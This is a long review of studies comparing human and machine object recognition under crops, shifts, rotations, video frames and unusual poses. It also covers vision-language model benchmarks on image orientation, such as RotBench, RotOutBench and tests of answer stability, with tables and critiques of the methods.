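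Small regions flip more often partly because the same change is proportionally larger for them. Shrinking a 75-pixel square by two pixels removes 5 percent of its area, while a 300-pixel square loses 1.3 percent. Enlarging the regions does not seem to be the cause, since Srivastava and colleagues got the same results with 224-pixel regions that needed no resizing.

They then picked 40 of the shrinking pairs at random and showed the two crops of each pair to separate groups of 20 Mechanical Turk workers, who chose one of ten broad categories such as dog, boat or furniture. People's success rate differed by 14.5 percent on average between the two crops, while the network's confidence differed by 56 percent.

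Human success is the share of people who chose the right category, while confidence is the probability that one network assigned to the right label. The predicted label can stay the same when confidence drops by half, or change after a tiny drop. The network's success rate fell from 100 percent to zero on these pairs only because Srivastava and colleagues had selected pairs in which it classified one image correctly and the other incorrectly. The human task was also easier, since a person only had to answer "dog", while ImageNet's labels distinguish breeds.

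The 14.5 percent figure for people may also contain a good deal of noise. If it is the average size of the difference between two crops, regardless of which did better, chance could account for most of it, because two groups of 20 people who each have a 70 percent chance of recognising a picture will differ by about 12 points on average. If it is instead the average advantage of the crop that the network got right, it is too large to be chance, and people share a little of the network's difficulty. Either way, most of the crops that change the network's answer have little effect on people.

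### Moving the object or moving the window

Srivastava and colleagues argue that this failure differs from the sensitivity to object position that Azulay and Weiss measured with photographs on a black field, because moving a crop window also changes what the image shows.

To test this, they used a small CIFAR-10 network whose second pooling layer takes the strongest response within a region. They enlarged that region in steps, from three pixels to the whole picture. With the largest region, the network's answer should hardly depend on where an object is.

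Larger pooling regions made the labels more stable for 12-pixel pictures on a black field. One-pixel moves changed the label in 75 percent of cases with small pooling regions but in only 10 percent with large ones, mostly near the edge of the field. For 12-pixel crops from the pictures, larger pooling regions reduced the share of fragile regions by only about 10 percent, leaving about 65 percent fragile. The pattern was the same when the crops were surrounded with black instead of enlarged.

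The theory of shift invariance predicts this result, because the window takes in new pixels when it moves. It is less clear from the experiment that the networks should have kept their labels. Moving a 12-pixel window by one pixel replaces a twelfth of what it shows, and the crop covers only 14 percent of a CIFAR-10 picture. The people in the study saw only ImageNet crops, and might well have been unsure about many of the tiny CIFAR-10 ones.

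### Who chooses the crops

Ullman and colleagues used people's answers to select crops and then tested machines on them, while Srivastava and colleagues selected crops using a network's answers and then tested people. In both studies, the drop was larger for the people or network whose answers had been used to select the crops. Funke, Borowski and colleagues therefore ran Ullman's downward search with a network in place of the human viewers in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021).

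They used BagNet-33, a network that classifies a picture from patches of 33 by 33 pixels and can therefore handle very small crops. At each step they cropped the picture or lowered its resolution, and kept the version with the highest predicted probability for the right label. When that probability fell below 0.5 for every reduced version, they measured the drop from the last version above 0.5 to the best one below it. The average drop on Ullman's pictures was 0.99. For a pair of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. The drop was also large on a subset of ImageNet pictures.

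This removes the reason for saying that machines lack a sharp limit of recognition, but it does not show that the network's limit is sharper than the human one. A single network's probability often jumps from nearly 1 to nearly 0, whereas the share of 40 people who recognise a patch changes more gradually because people differ.

Srivastava and colleagues compared human minimal images with a network's fragile regions on six of Ullman's pictures and found that their locations overlapped by less than 6 percent. The human minimal images centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head or wing, while the network's fragile regions contained mostly background. They also counted 13.4 fragile regions per picture for the network and 5.3 minimal images for people, but these counts are hard to compare because the network's search tried every position and the human search did not.

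### People need longer for a turned object

Rotating a picture in its own plane doesn't have to hide any part of the object. People can usually still name the object, but they take longer.

Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, timed 16 Harvard students as they named 36 watercolour drawings as fast as possible. Each drawing appeared once in each of six rounds, each time at a different orientation. The six orientations were 60 degrees apart. In the first round, naming time rose steadily with the angle from upright, and a straight line accounted for 74 percent of the variation in naming time between orientations.

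In later rounds people became faster and the effect of the angle shrank, leaving mainly a small advantage for upright drawings. Further experiments showed that this improvement did not carry over to new objects. An experiment that shows the same viewer the same object at several angles will therefore underestimate how much rotation affects recognition when the viewer first sees the object.

Jolicoeur also asked people whether a turned object would face left or right if it were upright, and found the same slowing for angles of up to 120 degrees. This suggested that people name a turned object by rotating it in their minds. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson later found evidence against this idea. Apparent rotary motion, such as the illusion of turning that people see after watching a spinning pattern, changed how fast they made the left-or-right decision but not how fast they named objects.

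Letters and digits seemed to be an exception, because several studies before 1985 found that rotating them had little or no effect on how long people took to identify them. But in 1984 Jolicoeur and Landau showed people single characters very briefly, then covered them with a pattern, and found that the number of errors rose in proportion to the angle of rotation. The effect of rotation can therefore depend on whether the experimenter measures time or errors, and on how long the picture stays in view.

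The effect of rotation on recognition can also depend on the possible answers. Lawson and Jolicoeur (1998), in *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures*, showed people a picture briefly and asked whether a word matched it. Rotation reduced performance, and reduced it more when the alternatives were objects that looked similar. Lawson (2003) also attributes the effects of rotation to the similarity between an object and the alternatives, and not to whether the task asks for a general name like "dog" or a specific one like "collie". An ImageNet classifier has to choose among 1,000 labels, many of them for animals that look alike, so a human test with easy alternatives will make rotation seem less harmful than it is for the classifier's task.

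### Objects in unusual poses

Objects can also turn in depth, so that a chair appears from below or a cannon from the front. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rendered 17 3D object models at many angles and tested 38 networks on them. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower than for nearly upright objects, depending on the network, and lowest when the object had turned by 90 degrees.

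The researchers did not test human viewers for comparison and judged the errors by eye. They thought a person would have done better than the best network when it mistook a tank rotated 90 degrees for a shield, but would have made the same mistake when it confused a hammerhead shark whose head was not visible with another kind of shark.

Two years later, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, added human viewers, which the earlier study lacked. They chose 51 objects from ImageNet's classes, rendered each in 180 random orientations without a background, and ran EfficientNet, the best network from the earlier study, on the images. They kept an upright view of each object, a rotated view that EfficientNet got right and, where one existed, a rotated view that it got wrong, for a total of 147 pictures.

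For each picture, 24 people chose between the right label and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's guesses. Half of them saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by half a second of flickering noise that interrupts further processing in the brain. The labels appeared after the noise. Later they saw the same pictures again with the labels beside them and no time limit, and took two seconds on average to answer.

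Ollikka and colleagues gave the same two-way choice to five image classifiers and seven models that also handle text, leaving EfficientNet out. The table gives the percentage of right answers, where guessing would score 50:

| Viewer | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
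| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

People who had enough time recognised the objects just as accurately after they were rotated, so the labels were still correct and the classifiers' errors on these pictures are real errors.

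Forced choice flatters a score because half of all guesses are right. If someone knows the answer for a share k of the pictures and guesses the rest, the expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 2

A score of 69.8 percent therefore corresponds to knowing about 40 percent of the answers, and 88.4 percent to knowing about 77 percent, so the extra 110 milliseconds nearly doubled the share of pictures people recognised.

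Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the turned views because EfficientNet had failed on them, which favours people in the comparison. Networks tend to make the same errors, and the five classifiers averaged 54.2 percent on those views. On the views that EfficientNet got right, they averaged 80.0 percent, and the best reached 82 percent. People without a time limit were nearly perfect on both sets, so a smaller gap would remain without this selection.

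The choice of wrong labels may also help people. For one view of a stretcher, the wrong label was "matchstick", probably because the stretcher's legs resemble matches. A person who does not recognise the object at first can still rule out a matchstick after seeing the two labels. The image classifiers only compared the scores they had already given to the two labels, without reassessing the image.

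The models that take text received both labels along with the picture, which may be one reason why most of them did better than the image classifiers. Ollikka and colleagues also consider larger or more varied training data, and the possibility that Gemini had been trained on the objects, since the three-dimensional models were available online. Gemini 1.5 Flash and people differed by about one picture in the 96 turned views. Rephrasing the question had a larger effect. On the views chosen because EfficientNet failed on them, it lowered Gemini's score from 95 to 91 percent and raised GPT-4o's from 76 to 78. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and have long had successors, so the ranking applies only to that generation.

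The scores of hurried people and of image classifiers are close, but their mistakes are not the same. To compare two viewers, Ollikka and colleagues counted how often both were right or both wrong on the same picture, and corrected for the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two viewers are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, they will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the pictures. If they agree on 79 percent instead, κ is 0.5. The classifiers agreed with each other significantly more than they agreed with people who had 40 milliseconds to look. Judging from examples, Ollikka and colleagues suspect that hurried people go by overall shape and networks by details. For instance, people confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, but the networks, which could use the pattern on the jellyfish,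 did not.

These results apply only loosely to the rotation tests described earlier, which turn the whole picture in its plane. Turning an object in depth can hide the part that identifies it, such as the face of a watch. Abbas and Deny found that most networks did slightly better when objects were turned in the plane, and that the EfficientNets, whose training included rotated pictures, were very robust to rotation of the whole picture.

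### Neighbouring frames of a video

Neighbouring video frames usually show nearly the same scene, with small natural changes as the camera or the object moves. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) used such frames to build two test sets, one from the video collection ImageNet-Vid and one from YouTube-BB. They picked one frame at random from each video and took the ten frames before it and the ten after it, about 0.3 seconds on each side.

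Four expert annotators checked whether neighbouring frames were similar by reviewing 71,660 pairs, each made up of the chosen frame and one neighbour. They were told to reject a pair if the label was wrong, if there was significant motion or a significant change of background or blur, or if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. They saw one pair at a time, because people who watch a whole sequence can miss large changes, an effect known as change blindness. They then reviewed the doubtful pairs again together and kept only those that a strict majority found similar.

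They rejected 19 percent of the pairs, which a test that assumed neighbouring frames were equivalent would have wrongly included. In the YouTube-BB set, they also corrected the labels of 41 percent of the chosen frames they accepted, mostly by adding objects that the original label had left out.

The measure is a worst-case accuracy, which counts a video as correct only if the classifier is right on every frame in the approved set, usually about 20 neighbours. Across 45 networks, median accuracy was 16 points lower on this measure than on the single chosen frame for ImageNet-Vid and 10 points lower for YouTube-BB. Gu and colleagues, who used many of the same videos but a less strict measure and no human review, had found a loss of about 3 percent for the best classifiers. As with one-pixel shifts, the result depends heavily on whether the tester measures the effect of a typical change or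 the worst of many.

To see how much the human review mattered, Shankar and colleagues scored a ResNet-152 with and without it:

| Test set | Human review | Chosen frame | Worst frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid | no | 80.3% | 64.1% | 16.2 |
| ImageNet-Vid | yes | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 |
| YouTube-BB | no | 88.1% | 78.1% | 10.0 |
| YouTube-BB | yes | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 |

(The paper reports that the drop shrank by 1.8 and 1.1 points, which does not match these accuracies.) Removing the pairs that people found dissimilar reduces the drop by only a tenth on the first set and by under a fifth on the second.

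Two frames can look similar without being equally easy to recognise. The annotators compared the frames side by side, with the label in front of them and as much time as they needed. Someone who saw only the worse frame might have hesitated over it. The frames also differ in blur, lighting and compression, so the test shows how well a classifier handles ordinary video, but not how much of the drop in accuracy comes from movement alone.

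### Letting people set the limits of a test

The grid search of Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees on the assumption that they were harmless. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, describe a way to derive such limits from human answers. Their principle is that a change which leaves people's decisions alone should also leave the machine's decisions alone. They apply it in four steps:

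1. For each kind of change, alter 1,000 pictures by random amounts.
2. Show every original and every altered picture to five Mechanical Turk workers for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise, and ask whether it shows a car. No worker sees two versions of the same picture.
3. Sort the pairs by how much the change degrades the picture visually, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Find the point on the scale where the workers do significantly worse than on the originals. The permitted range ends there.

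They set one limit for accuracy and another for unchanged answers. For brightness, both limits were 0.87. For contrast, people's accuracy held up to 0.77, but their answers began to change at 0.28, probably because some wrong answers became right while some right answers became wrong, as happens with classifiers.

Their eight changes cover noise, blur, frost, JPEG compression and altered brightness, contrast and colour, but include no shifts, rotations or crops. Their scale of visual change also works only for the kinds of change they tested. A one-pixel shift, for example, puts nearly every pixel out of line with the original but makes the object no harder to see. For rotations, a tester could use the angle as the scale and look for the angle at which people begin to make errors. Jolicoeur's data do not cover 30 degrees, because the smallest rotation in that experiment was 60 degrees.

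The limit would depend on how long people see each picture, and brief viewing would make it too lenient on machines by underestimating what people can recognise. In the comparison by Ollikka and colleagues, people got 88.4 percent of turned objects right after 150 milliseconds and 98.9 percent with unlimited time, so a limit based on 200 milliseconds of viewing would probably exclude poses that people recognise easily given a second or two. Funke and colleagues point out that a network has no equivalent of viewing time, so no duration is obviously the fair one.

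People can tolerate a wider range of shifts, crops and rotations when they only have to choose between "car" and "not a car". A worker who can make out only wheels and a windscreen will answer correctly, but could not tell a jeep from a minivan, as an ImageNet classifier must. The wider range suits a system that only has to detect cars, but is too wide for one that has to name the type of car.

Some online workers answer carelessly, which lowers scores on both original and altered pictures and makes a real drop harder to detect. Hu and colleagues used a qualification test and hidden checks to filter out such workers. The range of permitted changes ends only where the drop is statistically significant, so an experiment with fewer workers will tend to permit larger changes.

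The rule for machines reverses the burden of proof. A network passes only if the test shows, with 95 percent confidence, that its accuracy does not fall at all within the permitted range. For ResNet-50 under noise, the measured fall was 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the upper confidence limit was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45 points, and the network failed. Under this rule, even a network whose accuracy did not change would usually fail.

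## Vision-language models on pictures whose orientation matters

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and its language model writes an answer from these numbers and the question. A tester can therefore ask both what a photograph shows and which way up it is. Rotating the photograph should change the second answer but not the first.

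A model that ignored orientation would name the object equally well at every angle and get a perfect invariance score, failing only on the second question.

### Which way up is the photograph?

Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested in *RotBench* whether models can tell how far a picture has been rotated. They cropped photographs from an existing collection to squares, so that the shape would not reveal the answer, and turned each one anticlockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The model had to pick the right angle from these four.

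Some photographs, such as one of a tabletop seen from above, look much the same at any angle. One annotator therefore accepted photographs with obvious cues to their orientation, discarded those without any and flagged the doubtful ones. Three people then judged the orientation of each flagged photograph at all four angles, and Niu and colleagues dropped it if at least two of the three made a mistake. This left a large set of 300 photographs and a small set of 50. The paper's total of 350 counts 25 photographs twice because they are in both sets.

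The small set contains only photographs of the doubtful kind, so it is harder than a typical sample. The table gives the percentage of right answers on it, where guessing would score 25:

| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
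| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96 | 38 | 48 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |
| Molmo-7B-O | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Molmo-7B-O called every photograph upright, so its consistency is 100 percent but its accuracy is 25 percent.

The stronger models usually recognise an upside-down photograph but have trouble with sideways ones. A model that recognised sideways photographs but guessed the direction of rotation would average 50 percent over the 90 and 270 degree columns. GPT-5 averages 50 percent, and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o average between 43 and 47. With only 50 photographs, the difference between GPT-5's scores of 41 and 59 percent in the two columns may well be due to chance.

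When Niu and colleagues showed GPT-5 only sideways photographs and asked which of the two directions they had been turned, it was right 78% of the time. Since it has some ability to tell the directions apart, some of its errors in the four-way test must come from taking sideways photographs for upright or upside-down ones. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the two-way question, answering "anticlockwise" for 507 of 600 photographs.

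### Extra views and extra training

Captions, depth maps and outlines of the objects didn't reliably help, and neither did asking the models to reason step by step. In one case GPT-4o's reasoning treated a 90-degree anticlockwise turn and a 270-degree clockwise turn as different, although they are the same.

Showing several orientations at once helped some models. Niu and colleagues put the photograph in a grid with three copies, each rotated further, and told the model to find the most familiar-looking one and work back to the original's rotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 50 to 71 percent at 90 degrees and from 40 to 74 percent at 270 degrees. o3 improved from 48 to 75 percent at 270 degrees but fell from 45 to 31 percent at 90. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got worse even on upright photographs.

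Voting helped GPT-4o more. The program turns the photograph by another 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks the model about each version, subtracts the added turn from each answer and takes the most common result. Whatever the starting angle, one of the four versions is upright and one is upside down, and GPT-4o usually gets both right. Its scores at the four angles became 86, 88, 80 and 86 percent. The method takes four queries per photograph and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

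Niu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down photographs in the large set rose from 5 to about 80 percent. On sideways photographs, throughout training, accuracy at 270 degrees fell whenever accuracy at 90 degrees rose, and vice versa.

Detecting a picture's orientation isn't hard for a network built to do it. *Which Way Is Up?* (November 2026), a study of rotated photographs in 3D reconstruction, tested two small networks trained only for this task. They turned 95 to 100 percent of rotated photographs upright, but also turned 3 to 5 percent of those already upright. In an album with one rotated photograph in twenty, such a network could wrongly turn almost as many photographs as it corrected.

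### Later tests of rotation

Nobody appears to have published RotBench scores for models released in 2026, but two studies from that year test related abilities.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, April 2026) showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. In half of the questions the second picture was a rotated copy of the first, and in the other half it was a rotated copy of a different picture. GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, answered 99.5 percent of the questions about photographs correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 92.7 percent correctly. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, GPT-5.2 scored 75.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.9 percent. The characters are the better test of whether a model understands rotation, because photographs of different things are easy to tell apart without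 understanding it.

The models were also nearly perfect at naming the main object from seven options. This is weak evidence that they can handle rotation, because the question came with both pictures and the model could name the object from the upright one.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in October 2026. The strongest models noticed almost every time that an object had turned between two views, but they did little better than chance at judging even roughly how far it had turned. When asked for an exact angle, models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8 percent of the time.

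Models that misjudge orientation often still represent it internally. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the models' internal representations, and it judged rotation better than the models' own answers did. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) also found accurate orientation information in the vision encoders of several LLaVA models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The encoders in these models are therefore unlikely to be discarding orientation, which Niu and colleagues had suggested as one possible cause of the errors. The information seems to be lost later, when the language model turns the encoder's output into an answer.

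### Pictures that change meaning after a half-turn

RotBench tests whether models can identify the angle of rotation. RotOutBench, from June 2026, uses pictures that show something else after a half-turn, so the right answer to "what is this?" changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, collected 68 such pictures from the web, including ambiguous drawings, directional icons and lettering designed to be read both ways up. For each pair of views, two annotators checked that the views, question, reference answer and acceptable synonyms were consistent. They settled disagreements by discussion and removed pictures without a stable second reading.

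The other part consists of 342 short strings built from the characters b, d, p, q, 6 and 9, each of which becomes another of the six after a half-turn. Reversing the string and replacing each character with its turned counterpart gives the right answer, so "6dq9" becomes "6bp9".

Each model had three tasks: to read the original view, to read the rotated view, and to look at the original and predict what the rotated view would show. The percentages of right answers for four of the nine models were:

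| Model | Picture, original | Picture, rotated | Picture, predicted | Text, original | Text, rotated | Text, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 73.5 | 57.4 | 25.0 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 2.3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 69.1 | 57.4 | 26.5 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.9 | 41.2 | 8.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.0 | 57.4 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 1.2 |

All nine models did worse on the rotated pictures than on the originals, by 12 to 19 percentage points. Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the only one released in 2026, recognised 50 of the 68 originals and 39 of the rotated versions. The drop could be a weakness under rotation, but the rotated pictures may also be harder. The two views show different things, and the second reading of a trick drawing is often less obvious than the first. The annotators agreed that both readings were valid, but that doesn't show they are equally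 easy to recognise.

The text pairs remove this difference in difficulty. The set includes all one- and two-character strings, so for these the rotated views are the same strings in a different order. The gap disappears, with 96.2 percent right in both views. But a rotated string in these fonts is another upright string, so the text pairs do not test weakness under rotation either. Measuring how much harder the second pictures are would require showing each view to a separate group of people and comparing how many recognise it.

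When Wang, Liu and colleagues gave six of the models the strings as plain text instead of pictures, the models correctly predicted the string after a half-turn in 0.6 to 3.2 percent of cases. Explaining the rule in the prompt didn't help. The 2.3 percent prediction score with pictures should therefore not count as evidence about the models' vision.

### Do ordinary answers survive small changes?

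Most uses of these models involve ordinary questions about upright pictures, and the older kind of invariance test applies to these. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) altered each picture slightly and compared the model's answer with its original one. They shifted pictures cyclically sideways by up to 16 pixels, cropped or padded all sides by up to 16 pixels, shrank them to 90 percent, and rotated them by 30 degrees in either direction on a canvas enlarged so that nothing was cut off.

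In the table, the first figure is the percentage of altered pictures that got a different answer. The figure in brackets is the percentage of original pictures for which at least one alteration of that kind changed the answer.

| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 8 (19) | 7 (17) | 6 (17) |
| Crop or padding | 8 (18) | 7 (17) | 7 (17) |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 8 (15) | 8 (16) | 8 (17) |
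| Shrinking | 8 (8) | 6 (6) | 8 (8) |

The figures for shifts almost match those that Wani and colleagues found for Qwen3-VL-2B on other questions. As with image classifiers, the changed answers are concentrated on certain pictures. At GPT-4o's rate of 8 percent per shift, eight independent shifts would change the answer for about half of the pictures, but only 19 percent were affected. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 88 percent of the questions whose answers stayed the same under all visual changes, compared with 79 percent overall.

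GPT-4o's rate is 8 percent for every kind of change, which is a little suspicious. Some answers may be so close to a tie that any small difference changes them, and a commercial model can give different answers to identical inputs even with random sampling off. Repeating the unaltered question several times would show how much of the 8 percent comes from the alterations.

The questions come from NaturalBench, which was chosen to be hard for these models, so object naming is probably more stable. On another collection, SeedBench, at least one of eight shifts changed the answer for 16 percent of pictures when the question was about an object's identity and for 31 percent when it was about counting. The 16 percent is still high for naming, even though one changed answer in eight shifts is enough for a picture to count. In the comparison by Ollikka and colleagues, the models that did well on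 objects in unusual poses had only two labels to choose from.

Newer models have an additional source of instability because they adapt their processing to the size of the picture. A picture one pixel taller may be cut into two tiles instead of four. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, compared pairs of pictures that differed by one pixel in height or width. The difference changed the tiling or the patch grid in some pairs but not in the control pairs. Across seven models and four sets of questions, answers switched between right and wrong 5.6 percentage points more often when the tiling or grid changed. In one example, a one-pixel difference in height changed MiniCPM-V-4.5's answer from "24", which was correct, to "1".

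This is a good experiment because its control pairs separate the effect of resampling the picture from the effect of the new layout. When Lin, Luo and colleagues changed the layout but kept the picture fixed, more answers switched than when they resized the picture by one pixel and kept the layout fixed. In 59 percent of 300 such errors, the model could still read the right answer from the same input when told what to read.

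The position of text on the patch grid also affects how accurately a model reads it. In *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026), shifting a page of text by a few pixels within the 16-pixel grid brought DeepSeek-OCR's errors close to zero on nearly all pages in the range where it had begun to fail. This is the best result over many positions, so it shows that errors depend on position but not how often a random shift would help.

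### Pairs with a known changed answer

The tests of Rosenfeld and colleagues count every changed answer as a failure, but a large enough rotation changes the right answer to some NaturalBench questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model separate the questions that depend on orientation from those that don't, then rotated the pictures through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed much more often, as they should, but many answers to the other questions changed too.

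Without such sorting, a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found that the accuracy of nine models on MMBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, fell by an average of 10.3 points when pictures were flipped upside down and 6.9 points when they were mirrored. They scored flipped pictures against the original answers, so a model that correctly named the object on the left of a mirrored picture would be marked wrong.

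A pair whose right answer is known to change turns this problem into a measurement. Let T be a rotation with y(T(x)) ≠ y(x). The score is

paired accuracy = average over all x of 1{f(x) = y(x)} × 1{f(T(x)) = y(T(x))}

Paired accuracy requires the right answer on both views. A model that ignores the rotation gives both views the same answer, so it is wrong on at least one and scores 0, even though its consistency is 100 percent. Classifiers that cannot tell a 6 from a 9 have an error floor for the same reason. Counting how often the answer changes would not be enough, because a model that switched to a random wrong answer would look sensitive to orientation.

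With two options, random guessing gets both views right a quarter of the time, so a score well below 25 percent suggests that the model is too invariant rather than guessing at random.

The RotOutBench paper reports accuracy for each view separately, which is enough to set limits on how often a model was right on both. For text, Qwen3.5-VL-9B was right on 96.2 percent of each view, so it read both views correctly in at least 92.4 percent of pairs. It clearly doesn't treat a 6 and a 9 as the same. For pictures, the share of pairs it read correctly in both views is between 31 and 57 percent. In RotBench, GPT-5 was right at all four angles on at most 41 percent of photographs, its score at its worst angle.

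A model that can no longer detect a picture's orientation can also score well on consistency. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (Mithila, 2026), a master's thesis, reports that fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on 24 samples made its descriptions identical at every angle. A few questions about which way up the picture was would show whether the model could still detect orientation.

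When a model is asked which way an arrow points, rotating the arrow changes the correct answer. In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to name objects from 90 classes and to say which of eight directions an arrow pointed in. When orientation was varied, GPT-4o got 77.2 percent of the arrows right, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. On objects, Phi-3-Vision had a robustness score of 100 but an accuracy of 1.8 percent, much like the classifier that answers "airplane" to everything. The exact figures deserve caution, because several models have identical accuracies in the orientation test and the supposedly separate background test.

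Natural pictures with two stable readings are rare, so Wang, Liu and colleagues ended up with only 68. A program can draw any number of arrows and strings and compute the changed answer by rule, so these can make up most of such a test. Photographs, with a question about their orientation, can serve as a check that the result carries over to real scenes.
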